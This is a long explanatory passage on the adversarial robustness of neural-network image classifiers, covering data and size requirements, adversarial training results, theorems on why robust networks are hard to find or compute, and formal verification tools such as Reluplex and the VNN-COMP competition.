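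Yang and colleagues also have evidence that training methods are partly to blame. Under attack, one adversarially trained network classified 93% of its CIFAR-10 training images correctly, but only 44% of new ones. On SVHN, they added dropout, a standard technique that switches off random units during training, to a robust training method. Robust accuracy rose from 54% to 62%, and clean accuracy from 92% to 94%. Since both improved, the network trained without dropout had evidently not reached an unavoidable limit.

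### Training data

A large gap in accuracy between training and test images suggests a shortage of examples. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved that robust learning can require many more examples than ordinary learning. Their model has two classes, each a bell-shaped cloud of points in d dimensions. The centre of one cloud is a list of d numbers of about size 1, and the centre of the other is its negative. The noise in each dimension has a standard deviation σ proportional to d^(1/4), which for large d is much bigger than the numbers in the centre.

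One labelled example is enough for a clean error rate below 1%. For a robust error rate that low, the number of examples has to grow as ε²√d, up to constants and a logarithmic factor.

The factor arises because errors in the weights largely cancel on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can make them add up. Suppose d = 10,000, σ = 5 and every number in the centre is +1 or −1. If the learner uses a single example as its weights, each weight is the correct ±1 plus an error of about 5. On a new input, the score averages 10,000 in the right direction, with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so mistakes are very rare. An attacker who can change each number in the input by 0.25 can lower the score by 0.25 times the total size of the weights, errors included. That is about 10,200, enough to make the classifier wrong about half the time. If the learner averages 25 examples, the error in each weight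 falls to about 1, the attacker can lower the score by only about 2,900, and the attack almost never succeeds.

No learning algorithm can avoid this need for more data. After n examples, the best estimate of the centre has entries of about √n/σ. If every entry is smaller than ε, an attacker can subtract the estimate from inputs of one class and add it to inputs of the other. The two classes then look the same to anyone who has seen only those n examples, so any classifier trained on them can only guess. The attack works until n reaches about ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d.

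The number of examples a robust classifier needs depends on the type of data. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs made only of the values +1 and −1. A classifier for these inputs can first round every number to the nearer of the two, which undoes any change smaller than 1, and a single example is again enough. MNIST digits are almost purely black and white, and adding a similar step to a network greatly reduced the number of training images it needed to become robust. The same step made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

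### Network size

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure robustness by the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that causes it. If the constant is 4, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.4. They prove that a network with p weights that fits n noisy examples in d dimensions has a Lipschitz constant at least of order √(nd/p), ignoring logarithmic factors.

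CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images of d = 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. For a network with p = 10 million weights, √(nd/p) is about 4. Reducing it to 1 would take about 154 million weights, whereas about 50,000 are generally enough just to fit the labels.

To sketch the proof, suppose that every label is a coin toss between +1 and −1, and choose one function with Lipschitz constant L before seeing the data. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, meaning that a smooth function is nearly constant over most of the data. The function therefore takes at least one of the two values with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). About half of the n labels have that value, so the probability that the function fits them all is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A network with p weights can represent roughly exp(p) noticeably different functions. The probability that any of them fits is at most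 about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least about √(nd/p).

The theorem can apply to real labels even though they are not coin tosses. It requires only that the inputs do not fully determine the labels, perhaps because annotators made mistakes, and that the network fits the labels more closely than the best possible predictor would. To fit them that closely, the network has to match some of the noise, and the coin-toss argument applies to that noise. Without noise, there would be no such limit. If the label were the average brightness of an image, a tiny network could compute it smoothly for any number of images. Bubeck and Sellke note that developers might avoid the limit by stopping training once the error reaches the noise level. Training a large network and then compressing it into a small one does not avoid the limit unless the large one is exponentially large.

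The figure of 4 shows how the limit scales, but it is not a guaranteed value. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives a version with explicit constants, and in this example its guaranteed minimum for the Lipschitz constant is below 0.01. The limit is also weaker for data that are less strongly concentrated. Under a milder concentration assumption, and for networks with many more weights than examples, Peter's bound is of order n√d/p, or about 0.28 here, and for some data no better bound is possible. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) does not assume concentration. According to Peter, one of its bounds is of order √(n/p), or about 0.07 here.

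A network that exceeds the minimum size can still be fragile. Bubeck and Sellke describe a smooth function that fits any labels with only n(d + 1) stored numbers, by keeping every training example and surrounding it with a smooth bump of radius 1. But if the data are spread over a high-dimensional sphere of radius 1, nearly every new point is about 1.4 away from all the stored ones, so the function outputs 0, which is not a valid label. Extra weights also do not reliably make ordinary designs smooth. Peter cites work by Bombari and colleagues (2023) in which one simple kind of network stays fragile at every size, while another can become robust once p reaches about nd. In the models of Vilucchio and colleagues, extra parameters can help or harm, depending on how error is measured and how many parameters the model already has. Training can also settle on a fragile network even when a robust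 one of the same size exists.

Bubeck and Sellke speculated that robust networks for ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, would need at least 10 to 100 billion weights. Their estimate relies on a guess about how many dimensions photographs effectively have. In 2021, the networks that researchers were training for robustness on ImageNet had between 100 million and 1 billion weights.

### The record of adversarial training

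At each step, adversarial training searches for the most damaging allowed change to a training example and adjusts the weights to reduce the error on the altered version. In 2018, Tsipras and colleagues trained an ordinary CIFAR-10 network that was 92.2% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate against ℓ∞ changes of 8/255, which shift each pixel value by at most eight brightness steps. An adversarially trained version reached 79.6% on clean images and 41.9% against the same size of change.

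The best robust accuracy at this attack size had risen to 71% by 2023. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) raised it to 73.7%, with a clean accuracy of 93.7%. They trained a larger network on 500 million examples, most of them generated by other models. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained networks in RobustBench, a public ranking, with ordinary ones. The most robust CIFAR-10 network had a robust accuracy of 75.3% and a clean accuracy of 93.6%. RobustBench uses a fixed set of four attacks, so a stronger attack might lower its robust accuracy figures.

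| Benchmark and attack size | Average clean accuracy of robust networks | Average robust accuracy | Best ordinary network, clean | Average clean accuracy lost against a similar ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 99.5% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 99.5% | 3.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 96.1% | 17.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 91.0% | 8.5 points |

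The last column is the fairest estimate of the accuracy lost to robustness, because it compares networks of similar design. The best ordinary networks often have better designs as well. The estimate is still rough, since Bunzel had to use a related design rather than the same one for about half of the comparisons. Robust networks usually lose clean accuracy, but two exceeded their ordinary counterparts by about 0.4 points each.

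Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated the robust accuracy that the current approach could reach with larger networks and more data. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on 5 million to 100 million generated images. They fitted a formula to the results, with one term that shrinks as the network grows, another that shrinks as the data grow, and a constant that remains however large both become. The constant corresponds to a maximum robust accuracy of about 90% on CIFAR-10. Matching human performance, which they also put at about 90%, would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time. That estimate assumes the training methods and network designs of 2024, and better ones could reduce the computation needed.

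The human figure of 90% comes from three members of the research team, who labelled the 2,629 attacked images that had fooled the best network and got about 64% right on average. The figure assumes that people would correctly label all the images that the network got right. The images were also designed to fool the network, and an attack aimed at people might fool them more often.

The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because the attack had made the original object unrecognisable or made it look like a different one. Without these images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.5% and the human estimate to 96.5%. So even when classes are as far apart as Yang and colleagues measured, a change of eight brightness steps can alter what people see. To get a perfect score on this benchmark, a classifier would have to give the original label even when the picture no longer shows that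 object.

A buyer can use these figures to estimate a break-even point. If an ordinary CIFAR-10 network gets 99.5% of unaltered images and no altered ones right, while the most robust network gets 93.6% of unaltered images and 75.3% of altered ones right, the robust network makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. Yang and colleagues point out that a self-driving car will rarely meet an altered street sign, so its designer may be tempted to choose the more accurate network over the robust one.

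## Robust networks that exist but that training does not find

A developer who accepts lower accuracy, collects more data and pays for a larger network still has to find weights that make the network robust. Several theorems describe tasks for which a robust network exists but ordinary training methods do not find it. The architecture may be too small, the weights may be impossible for any algorithm to compute, the search may take too long, or gradient descent may tend to end at fragile networks. A developer can choose another architecture or training method, but can do nothing about weights that no algorithm can compute.

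### A task with a fragile shortcut

Bastounis and colleagues published the final version of their theorem on fixed architectures in November 2025. The theorem's meaning depends on the order in which the choices are made.

1. Take any labelling rule from a certain infinite family, and any perturbation size ε.
2. There are then infinitely many data distributions, which may depend on ε, for which the rest of the theorem holds.
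3. Take any architecture and any whole number q, and draw enough training and test examples from one of these distributions.
4. With high probability, some network of that architecture labels every example correctly. But every network of that architecture, however someone trained it, gives a wrong answer on at least q of the examples after a change smaller than ε to at most two of the input's numbers.
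5. If ε is small enough, a ReLU network with a different architecture labels every example correctly, and still does so after any change of up to ε.

In one version of the proof, the first number of each input is 2/3, 2/5, 2/7 or a later member of this sequence, and the correct labels alternate, with 0 for 2/3, 1 for 2/5, 0 for 2/7 and so on. The second number marks the label. It is 0 when the label is 0, and a tiny value δ, smaller than ε, when the label is 1.

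A network can label every training example and every future one correctly by dividing the flag by δ. An attacker can then make it answer 0 instead of 1 by subtracting δ from the flag. The correct label depends only on the first number, so the attack doesn't change it and succeeds even under the error-region definition.

A small network that ignores the flag can't label all the inputs correctly. Without the flag, the inputs lie on a line and their labels alternate. Along a line, the output of a ReLU network consists of straight pieces. One hidden layer (a layer between input and output) of N units gives at most N + 1 pieces, because each unit switches on or off at a single point. Each further layer multiplies the maximum by its own width plus one. On a straight piece the score can cross the threshold only once, so it can't match three neighbouring labels such as 0, 1, 0, and some answers must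 be wrong once the inputs far outnumber the pieces. The stable network that Bastounis and colleagues construct has about two hidden units for each distinct input, so it has to grow with the data.

### What the theorem implies for networks in use

The theorem requires at least C · (qP)^(3/2) examples, where P is the maximum number of straight pieces and C is about 4 million in the proof. For q = 1, the minimum is 4 billion examples with one hidden layer of 100 units and more than 10³⁶ with ten such layers. A better proof might require fewer, but the current theorem does not apply to deep networks trained on any dataset that people could collect.

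The number of guaranteed failures grows only as the 2/3 power of the sample size, so their share of the sample tends to zero. A network of moderate size, with 400 hidden units, can protect most of the data in this task because it can label the first 200 members of the sequence from the first number alone, and those members make up 92% of the distribution in the proof.

Step 5 proves that a stable alternative exists, but only for extremely small changes. The guaranteed radius is (Cn)⁻⁴, where n is the size of the training set or the test set, whichever is larger, divided by the permitted probability of failure. With C at 4 million, this radius is always below 10⁻⁵⁰. It is this small partly because the proof is loose, but also because the correct labels are very sensitive to small changes. Among 1,000 examples, the one with the smallest first number typically lies about a million places along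 the sequence, where the correct label changes over a distance of less than 10⁻¹². Such a difference is too small to show up in a picture with 256 brightness levels. For changes as large as one brightness step, the theorem does not guarantee that a stable network exists.

Bastounis and colleagues conclude that standard deep learning cannot cure instability, even with adversarial training or more data, because developers fix the architecture before training. That is right for the tasks in the theorem. But developers usually choose a network's size with the amount of data in mind, and the theorem does not cover a network that grows fast enough with the data. The researchers also say that a different method may cure the instability.

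The flag is an extreme version of something that may well happen with real images. A network can rely on features that predict the label but that a small change erases, like the weak features in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. The theorem does not show how often this happens in photographs or medical scans, so experiments are needed to find out.

### Weights that no algorithm can compute

A larger network helps only if some algorithm can find its weights. Bastounis and colleagues prove a second theorem about this for every architecture and every training algorithm, including randomized ones. For each algorithm, there are training sets on which some network of the given architecture comes as close as desired to the lowest possible training error. But the algorithm can't reliably compute that network's outputs, even on the training examples. For any probability p below ½, there are training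 sets on which its answers are off by about ¼ or more with probability above p.

The theorem assumes that an algorithm can read each input number to as many binary digits as it needs, but never to all of them. Bastounis and colleagues justify this assumption by pointing out that even 1/3 has no finite binary form, so a computer has to round it when storing it.

No small network can fit the alternating labels if the flag is 0 for every input, but a small network fits them perfectly if the flag is δ for the inputs with label 1, however small δ is. An algorithm that has read a million digits of the flag and found only zeros can't distinguish the two cases. The best networks in the two cases have clearly different outputs, so any answer the algorithm gives is wrong in one of them. Even if it guesses randomly, its probability of being right can't be above ½ in both cases.

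Such a problem can become solvable if less accuracy is required. Bastounis and colleagues describe an error threshold above which an algorithm can find a solution and below which none can. The threshold in their theorem is coarse, because an algorithm that always answers ½ is already within about ½ of every label, and the theorem implies that no algorithm can reliably halve that error.

*The difficulty of computing stable and accurate neural networks* (Colbrook, Antun and Hansen, 2022) studies inverse problems, such as reconstructing an image from a scanner's measurements. It proves that for any whole number K above 2, there are problems for which a good network exists but no algorithm has more than a ½ chance of computing one accurate to K digits. An algorithm can reach K − 1 digits, but only with unlimited training data. A limited number of examples is enough for K − 2 digits. If K is 10,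 few users would notice the limit, but if K is 3, a limited dataset gives only one correct digit.

In *Computability of Classification and Deep Learning*, Boche, Fojtik and colleagues (2025) asked which of these limits remain on digital hardware. They proved that when a network with unknown real-valued weights produced the training data, no algorithm can always recover an equivalent network exactly. An algorithm that works from ever better approximations can only compute continuous functions, so nearly identical data must lead it to nearly identical weights. But some pairs of networks have nearly identical outputs even though every set of weights that produces one is far from every set that produces the other, so no such algorithm can recover both correctly.

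An algorithm can still find an approximate match by going through all networks with rational weights, one after another, until one fits the training data to within the chosen error. The search must end because a network that fits the data exists. The same search would never end on the alternating labels with every flag at 0, because no network of the given size fits them. This is why the positive result of Boche and colleagues does not contradict the theorem of Bastounis and colleagues.

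If the weights and inputs are whole numbers, an algorithm can match the training data exactly. If there are only finitely many possible inputs, such as all pictures of a given size with 256 brightness levels, every classifier is computable, because a program could in principle store every input and its label in a table. Boche and colleagues warn, however, that if the original problem is continuous and uncomputable, no algorithm can determine in general where the rounded version agrees with it.

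Medical scans reach a computer as whole numbers, so uncomputability need not prevent training a classifier on them. But the searches in these proofs are too slow to be practical, because even a network with only 100 weights, each with 256 possible values, has more than 10²⁴⁰ possible settings.

### Robust learning that takes too long

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why classifiers are fragile: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or researchers have not yet found the right algorithm. The paper gives evidence that computation might be the main obstacle and that data is not.

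They prove that if one of M known candidates is a robust classifier for the task, the number of examples needed to find a good one grows only with the logarithm of M, so twice as many examples are enough when the number of candidates is squared. In the task of Schmidt and colleagues, where robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning, there are essentially 2^d possible versions of the task, so about d examples are enough. The method tests every candidate under attack on the training examples and keeps the best one, but no computer could ever finish testing 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates.

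Bubeck and colleagues use the statistical-query model to show that more sophisticated methods also fail. In this model, a learning algorithm can query only averages over the data, not individual examples. One such average is the share of images in one class whose top left pixel is bright. Each answer is accurate to within a stated error τ. Gradient descent fits this model because each step uses an average over examples. Most other standard methods also fit, but methods that compare a new input with individual stored examples do not. Answering T queries takes about T/τ² examples, so 1,000 queries with an error of 0.01 take about 10 million examples.

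The task hides the difference between two classes in a few directions of a d-dimensional space. In every other direction, both classes follow the same bell curve. Along the hidden directions, the values of each class cluster around certain points like the teeth of a comb, and the clusters of one class fall between those of the other. Both distributions match the bell curve's mean, variance and many higher moments (averages of higher powers of the values). Anyone who knows the hidden directions can separate the classes robustly. Without that knowledge, measuring an average over the data reveals almost nothing unless the average happens to involve nearly the right directions, and the number of possibilities is exponential in d.

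So far this task is hard to learn even without robustness. Bubeck and colleagues therefore add one more number to each input, which is 0 for one class and a small value ρ for the other. The task is now easy to learn without robustness, because a simple classifier can determine the label from this number. But an attacker who may change the input by more than ρ can erase the difference between the two values, as with the flag. About d examples contain enough information to learn the task robustly, but any statistical-query method needs an exponential number of queries to do so.

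The robust classifier in that task withstands changes much smaller than the inputs, whose length is about √d. Later the same year, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues constructed a task whose robust classifier withstands changes comparable in size to the inputs (*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, 2018). One class consists of random strings of bits, and the other of strings from a generator whose output looks random to anyone who doesn't know the two prime factors of a large number. Anyone who knows the factors can tell the classes apart quickly. The generator can produce only a tiny share of all strings, so a typical random string differs in many places from every string the generator can produce, which allows the classifier to withstand large changes.

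Without the factors of N, no polynomial-time algorithm (one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size) does much better than guessing on all such tasks. This relies on a standard assumption in cryptography, that no fast method can tell which numbers are squares modulo N. The result also covers algorithms that look at individual examples. An extra number that reveals the label again makes the task easy when robustness isn't needed.

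The researchers built a secret into both tasks, and nobody has found anything like it in photographs. Bubeck and colleagues say the most important question for their thesis is whether robust classifiers are also hard to learn from natural data. They consider it difficult to answer because there is no agreed description of what natural images look like. They also take human vision as evidence that robust image classifiers exist. Since people learn to see within a few years, learning such a classifier may also be computationally feasible, although people start with a visual system shaped by evolution.

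### Where gradient descent ends up

Ordinary training can also miss a robust network that is easy to write down. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proves this for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. Many sets of weights usually fit the same training examples, and the training method determines which set the network ends up with, an effect called the method's implicit bias.

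Earlier theorems describe this bias for gradient descent with very small steps and two common measures of error. Once the network labels every training example correctly, further training keeps enlarging the weights, but their proportions approach those of a stationary point of an optimization problem. The problem is to make the weights as small as possible while every training example keeps a score of at least 1 on the correct side of zero. For a classifier that only adds up weighted inputs, small weights place the boundary far from the examples, so the bias helps robustness, but in a network with ReLU units the same bias can reduce robustness.

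Vardi and colleagues illustrate the conflict with an example, given here for 10,000 dimensions. There are 10,000 training inputs. Each has the value 100 in one place and 0 everywhere else, with a different place for each input. Half of them have the label +1 and half −1. Two networks fit these data, each with one unit per training input:

- *Network A*: unit i computes max(0, 0.02xᵢ − 1), where xᵢ is the i-th number of the input.
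- *Network B*: unit i computes max(0, 0.01xᵢ).

Both networks compute a score by adding the outputs of the units for +1 inputs and subtracting those of the units for −1 inputs. On each training input, one unit outputs 1 and the others output 0, so the score is exactly +1 or −1.

In network A, an attacker has to raise another number from 0 to 50 before its unit switches on, and no change of ℓ2 size below 50 flips the label. Network B has smaller weights, so it does better by the criterion that training follows, but all its idle units are very close to switching on. If an attacker takes an input labelled +1 and raises the 5,000 numbers that belong to the −1 inputs by 0.04 each, each number's unit outputs 0.0004. Together, these outputs subtract 2 from the score, lowering it from 1 to −1. The change to the input has an ℓ2 size of only 2.8.

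The theorem shows that under certain assumptions every network at which training can end is fragile in this way. All inputs must have length √d and be nearly perpendicular to one another, and both labels must be reasonably common. The number of examples can be at most about d/3 if the inputs are exactly perpendicular, or about √d, ignoring a logarithmic factor, if they are random. A single perturbation, added to the inputs with one label and subtracted from those with the other, then flips the network's label for every training example. For random inputs, the perturbation's size is of order d^(1/4), again ignoring logarithms. Yet a network exists that withstands changes of order √d. In 10,000 dimensions, these orders of magnitude are 10 and 100.

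The perturbation depends only on the training data, so it works against every network with one hidden layer that training could produce from those data, whatever the network's width and starting weights. This agrees with what is seen in real networks, where one perturbation often makes a network misclassify many images, and a perturbation made for one network often works against others.

Real image collections don't meet these assumptions. CIFAR-10 has many more training images than values per image, and photographs are far from perpendicular to one another because their values are all positive. Vardi and colleagues relax the limit on the number of examples by applying it only to those with the lowest scores. They also experimented with larger training sets, using up to 31,600 random points in up to 1,000 dimensions. In each of these larger sets, at least 92% of the points had scores within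 10% of the lowest, and one perturbation much smaller than √d flipped the network's classification of all of them. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. However, the labels were also random, so the networks could only memorise them, and training continued until the total error was below 10⁻³⁰, far beyond the usual stopping point.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023) extends the theory to data with a learnable structure, in which the inputs form clusters that lie far apart. The trained network labels new inputs accurately but is still fragile, even though a robust network exists for the same data. Large gaps between classes, like those Yang and colleagues measured in image collections, are therefore not enough for ordinary training to produce a robust network.

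These theorems cover training on unaltered examples. In the 10,000-dimensional example, adversarial training with a budget of 3 would include the changes that fool network B. Network B therefore could not reach zero training error, whereas network A would label all the altered inputs correctly. The gains from adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also suggest that much of the fragility of ordinary networks comes from how people train them.

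## Whether a given network can be proved safe

A developer can attack a finished network and count how often the attacks succeed, but a stronger attack may later succeed where these failed. Verification can prove that a network keeps its label under every change of size ε, including changes made by attacks that nobody has invented yet. Researchers have proved safety properties of networks that help aircraft avoid collisions. They have also proved that verification is probably very slow for some networks, and that no algorithm can verify every possible program.

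Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, state the property to verify as a precondition on the network's inputs and a postcondition on its outputs, which must hold whenever the precondition does. For robustness, the precondition is that the input is within ε of a given picture, and the postcondition is that the label is still correct. A verifier returns "proved", "violated" or "unknown", and usually includes an input that violates the property when it returns "violated". It is sound if every property it reports as proved holds. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. A verifier is complete if it never returns "unknown" and every violation it reports is real.

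### Turning a logic puzzle into a network

Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-hard. They did this by translating logic puzzles into networks. A puzzle consists of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate this clause:

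y = 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − (1 − x₂) − x₃).

The clause is false only when x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 and x₃ = 0. In that case the ReLU outputs 1 and y is 0. Any other combination subtracts at least 1 inside the brackets, so the ReLU outputs 0 and y is 1. A network with one such unit for each of n clauses can add up their y values, and the total is n only if every clause is true.

The inputs of a network can also take values between 0 and 1, which would ruin the translation. If every variable is ½, every clause of three different variables gets a y of 1, even in a puzzle with no solution. Two more ReLUs per variable prevent this. They compute max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½), which is the distance between x and ½, and the precondition for a solution is that this distance equals ½. Only 0 and 1 satisfy it. (Katz and colleagues use a similar pair of units, but the condition they print also lets through values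 in the middle of the range, so the proof needs a correction like this one.)

A verifier that proves "no input gives a total of n with every distance at ½" has shown that the puzzle has no solution. A verifier that was complete and fast on all networks would therefore quickly solve all such puzzles, along with every other problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. Searching for a counterexample is itself a problem in NP, because anyone can check a proposed counterexample by running the network once.

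P versus NP is the question of whether a fast method exists for all problems in NP. In September 2026, OpenAI set an unreleased model to work on it and the five other open Millennium Prize problems, according to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). A week later the company published a proof for one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, along with a computer check of the proof. The News International's *AI and P vs NP problem* (2026) described P versus NP as still unsolved on 28 November. Most computer scientists expect that no fast method exists for all problems in NP. If they are right, every complete verifier is slow on some networks, though not necessarily on any that people would want to use.

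### The collision-avoidance networks

Katz and colleagues tested their verifier, Reluplex, on a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision. The original design looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. The prototype replaced the table with 45 networks that together take up less than 3 megabytes. Each network receives five numbers describing the distance, angles and speeds of the two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Engineers had tested an earlier version in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but such tests can't rule out a wrong answer between the tested points.

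Each network has 300 ReLUs, each either on or off. Once their states are fixed, the network is a linear function, and linear programming can check the property quickly. But 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

Reluplex avoids nearly all of them. It searches for a counterexample with a linear-programming method, temporarily allowing a ReLU's input and output to disagree and then repairing them. It splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only if it has had to repair the same ReLU five times. It also tracks the range of values that each ReLU's input can take, and rules out the "off" case if the input must be positive. Katz and colleagues found that after splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs, these ranges often determined which case applied to each of the others.

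| Property | Result | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is far away and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays on the good side of a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (first version) | Proved for 42 networks | 7.8 hours |
| The same (second version) | Proved for 42 networks | 3.5 hours |
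| If the other aircraft is near and coming from the left, the advice is "strong right" | Proved for the one network tested | 5.4 hours |
| If the vertical separation is large, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the one network tested | – |
| If the vertical separation is large and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | Counterexample in the one network tested | 11 hours |

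The 7.8 hours of proofs took about 52,000 splits, or some 1,200 per network. The counterexample in the last row confirmed a fault that engineers had already noticed in simulations, and they planned to retrain the network. Another property, that "clear of conflict" is never the worst-scoring advice when the other aircraft is far away and slow, failed for 35 networks. The engineers decided this behaviour was acceptable because the networks are meant to favour repeating their previous advice. The property had described what they wanted poorly, and a proof of such a property would have been just as misleading as this failure.

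Katz and colleagues also used Reluplex to prove robustness around individual inputs. The time needed grew steeply with the size of the change allowed, and for one input it rose from 6 seconds at an ℓ∞ size of 0.01 to about 4 hours at 0.1. Proving robustness for all inputs at once requires two copies of the network, and they managed this only for small networks. Reluplex rounds its numbers to save time, so its proofs carry a small risk of error.

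NP-hardness describes the worst case, so it is a poor guide to how long a particular proof will take. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) concludes from worst-case hardness and four other arguments that a safety-critical AI system is logically impossible. It counts a system as safe only if a proof rules out catastrophic harm for every possible input. Yao argues that checking this is as hard as the hardest problems of its kind, so it could take longer than the age of the universe for powerful systems. A worst-case theorem cannot support the conclusion that safety-critical AI is impossible, and the ACAS Xu proofs, which took hours, are evidence against it.

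### The size of network that verifiers can handle

Developers of verifiers compare their tools in an annual competition. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports 8 teams and 25 sets of problems, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports 11 teams and 30 sets. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with an AI coding tool, came second with 3,108. The problems included the ACAS Xu properties, each with a time limit of under two minutes.

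The largest network in the competition has 138 million weights and takes images of 150,528 values, though in some of its problems the attacker can change only one pixel. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, are harder to verify. The competition's two image-classifying transformers have two or three layers, at most 76,000 weights and an accuracy of about 60%. In their problems, the attacker can change each pixel value by only one brightness step.

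The winner's 94% success rate is a poor guide to networks in general, because the people who propose the problems often remove those that are too easy and choose networks that the tools have some chance of handling. Tests on six image classifiers, all trained in ways designed to make verification easier, give a better indication. α,β-CROWN checked 10,000 test images on each network, with up to 1,000 seconds per image. It left 5% of the 60,000 cases unresolved overall, and 14% for the worst network.

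Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change to the image alters the label. The table compares the four of these classifiers that work on CIFAR-10.

| Attack size (ℓ∞) | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% |
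| 8/255 | Standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% |

For the larger attack, the most robust network in Bunzel's comparison had a clean accuracy of 93.6%, but its robustness was not proved. A buyer who insists on proof must accept a clean accuracy about 36 points lower.

Proofs about image-recognition networks cover only the test images and images close to them, so a new photograph needs a new proof. For ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, engineers could write "directly ahead" as a range of distances and angles, and one proof covered every encounter in that range. Nobody can write "a picture containing a pedestrian" as a set of conditions on pixel values, so a car maker can't use a verifier to prove that a network recognises all pedestrians.

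Verifiers, like other programs, have bugs. In 2026 the organisers counted 94 wrong answers or missing counterexamples from the tool in fourth place, 58 from another, and one from the winner. To catch such errors, they include problems with known answers. One set consists of 100 random logic puzzles with up to 100 variables, turned into networks in much the same way as above. Half of the puzzles have solutions. Another set contains counterexamples that standard attacks are unlikely to find, so a faulty verifier will report a false proof. The organisers eventually want to require tools to produce full proofs that a separate program can check.

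### Intervals and lost information

Because complete verification is slow, most tools start with a faster method that may return "unknown". One of the simplest is interval analysis, which replaces each number in the network's calculation with a range certain to contain it. This takes little more time than running the network, and the result is always sound, but the ranges can be much too wide. For example, x − x is always 0, but if x lies between 0 and 1, interval analysis treats the two copies of x as unrelated numbers in that range and gives a range of −1 to 1 for the difference.

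The same thing happens in a network with the score 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x). This score equals 1 − |x|, so it is at least 0.2 for inputs from −0.8 to 0.8. Interval analysis gives each of the two ReLUs a range from 0 to 0.8 and subtracts both maxima, although only one ReLU can be above 0 at a time. The resulting lower bound is −0.6, so interval analysis cannot prove that the score stays positive.

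*The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that no redesign of a network can completely remove this limit of interval analysis. The paper uses a task with three points on a line, at −2, 0 and 2, with alternating labels. The network should give every input less than 1 away from a point the same label as that point. The sign of 1 − |x| gives the correct label for all of these inputs. But for every ReLU network, whatever its depth or layout, there is some range of inputs with the same correct label for which interval analysis fails to prove that the network assigns that label throughout.

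A stronger limit has been proved for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose the points are 2 apart and the labels have to hold within a distance α of each point, where α is at most 1. Interval analysis can't prove the robustness of any such network if there are at least 2/α + 5 points. For α = 0.1, that is 25 points, even though the regions around them are far apart. Robust networks with one hidden layer exist for any number of points, but their scores have to rise and fall repeatedly. This requires ReLUs whose slopes largely cancel, whereas interval analysis adds up the sizes of the slopes.

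Mirman and colleagues believe these results help explain why certified accuracy is so far below ordinary accuracy. The three-point theorem is weak evidence for this because it relies on regions that touch. Mirman and colleagues cite an earlier theorem showing that interval analysis can approximate the true range of a suitable network as closely as desired. So if there is any fixed gap between the regions, interval analysis can prove some deeper network robust. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues measured gaps between classes that are several times the usual attack size. The theorem about networks with one hidden layer does allow gaps, but most image classifiers have many layers.

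A verifier can also recover the lost information by splitting the range from −0.8 to 0.8 at zero. One of the two ReLUs is then off in each half, and interval analysis finds the correct lower limit of 0.2 in both. Alternatively, the verifier can describe each unit's output by linear formulas in the inputs, in which x − x cancels. α,β-CROWN combines such formulas with splitting, but each split can double the number of cases, so in the worst case it is as slow as any other complete verifier.

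### Proof by random noise

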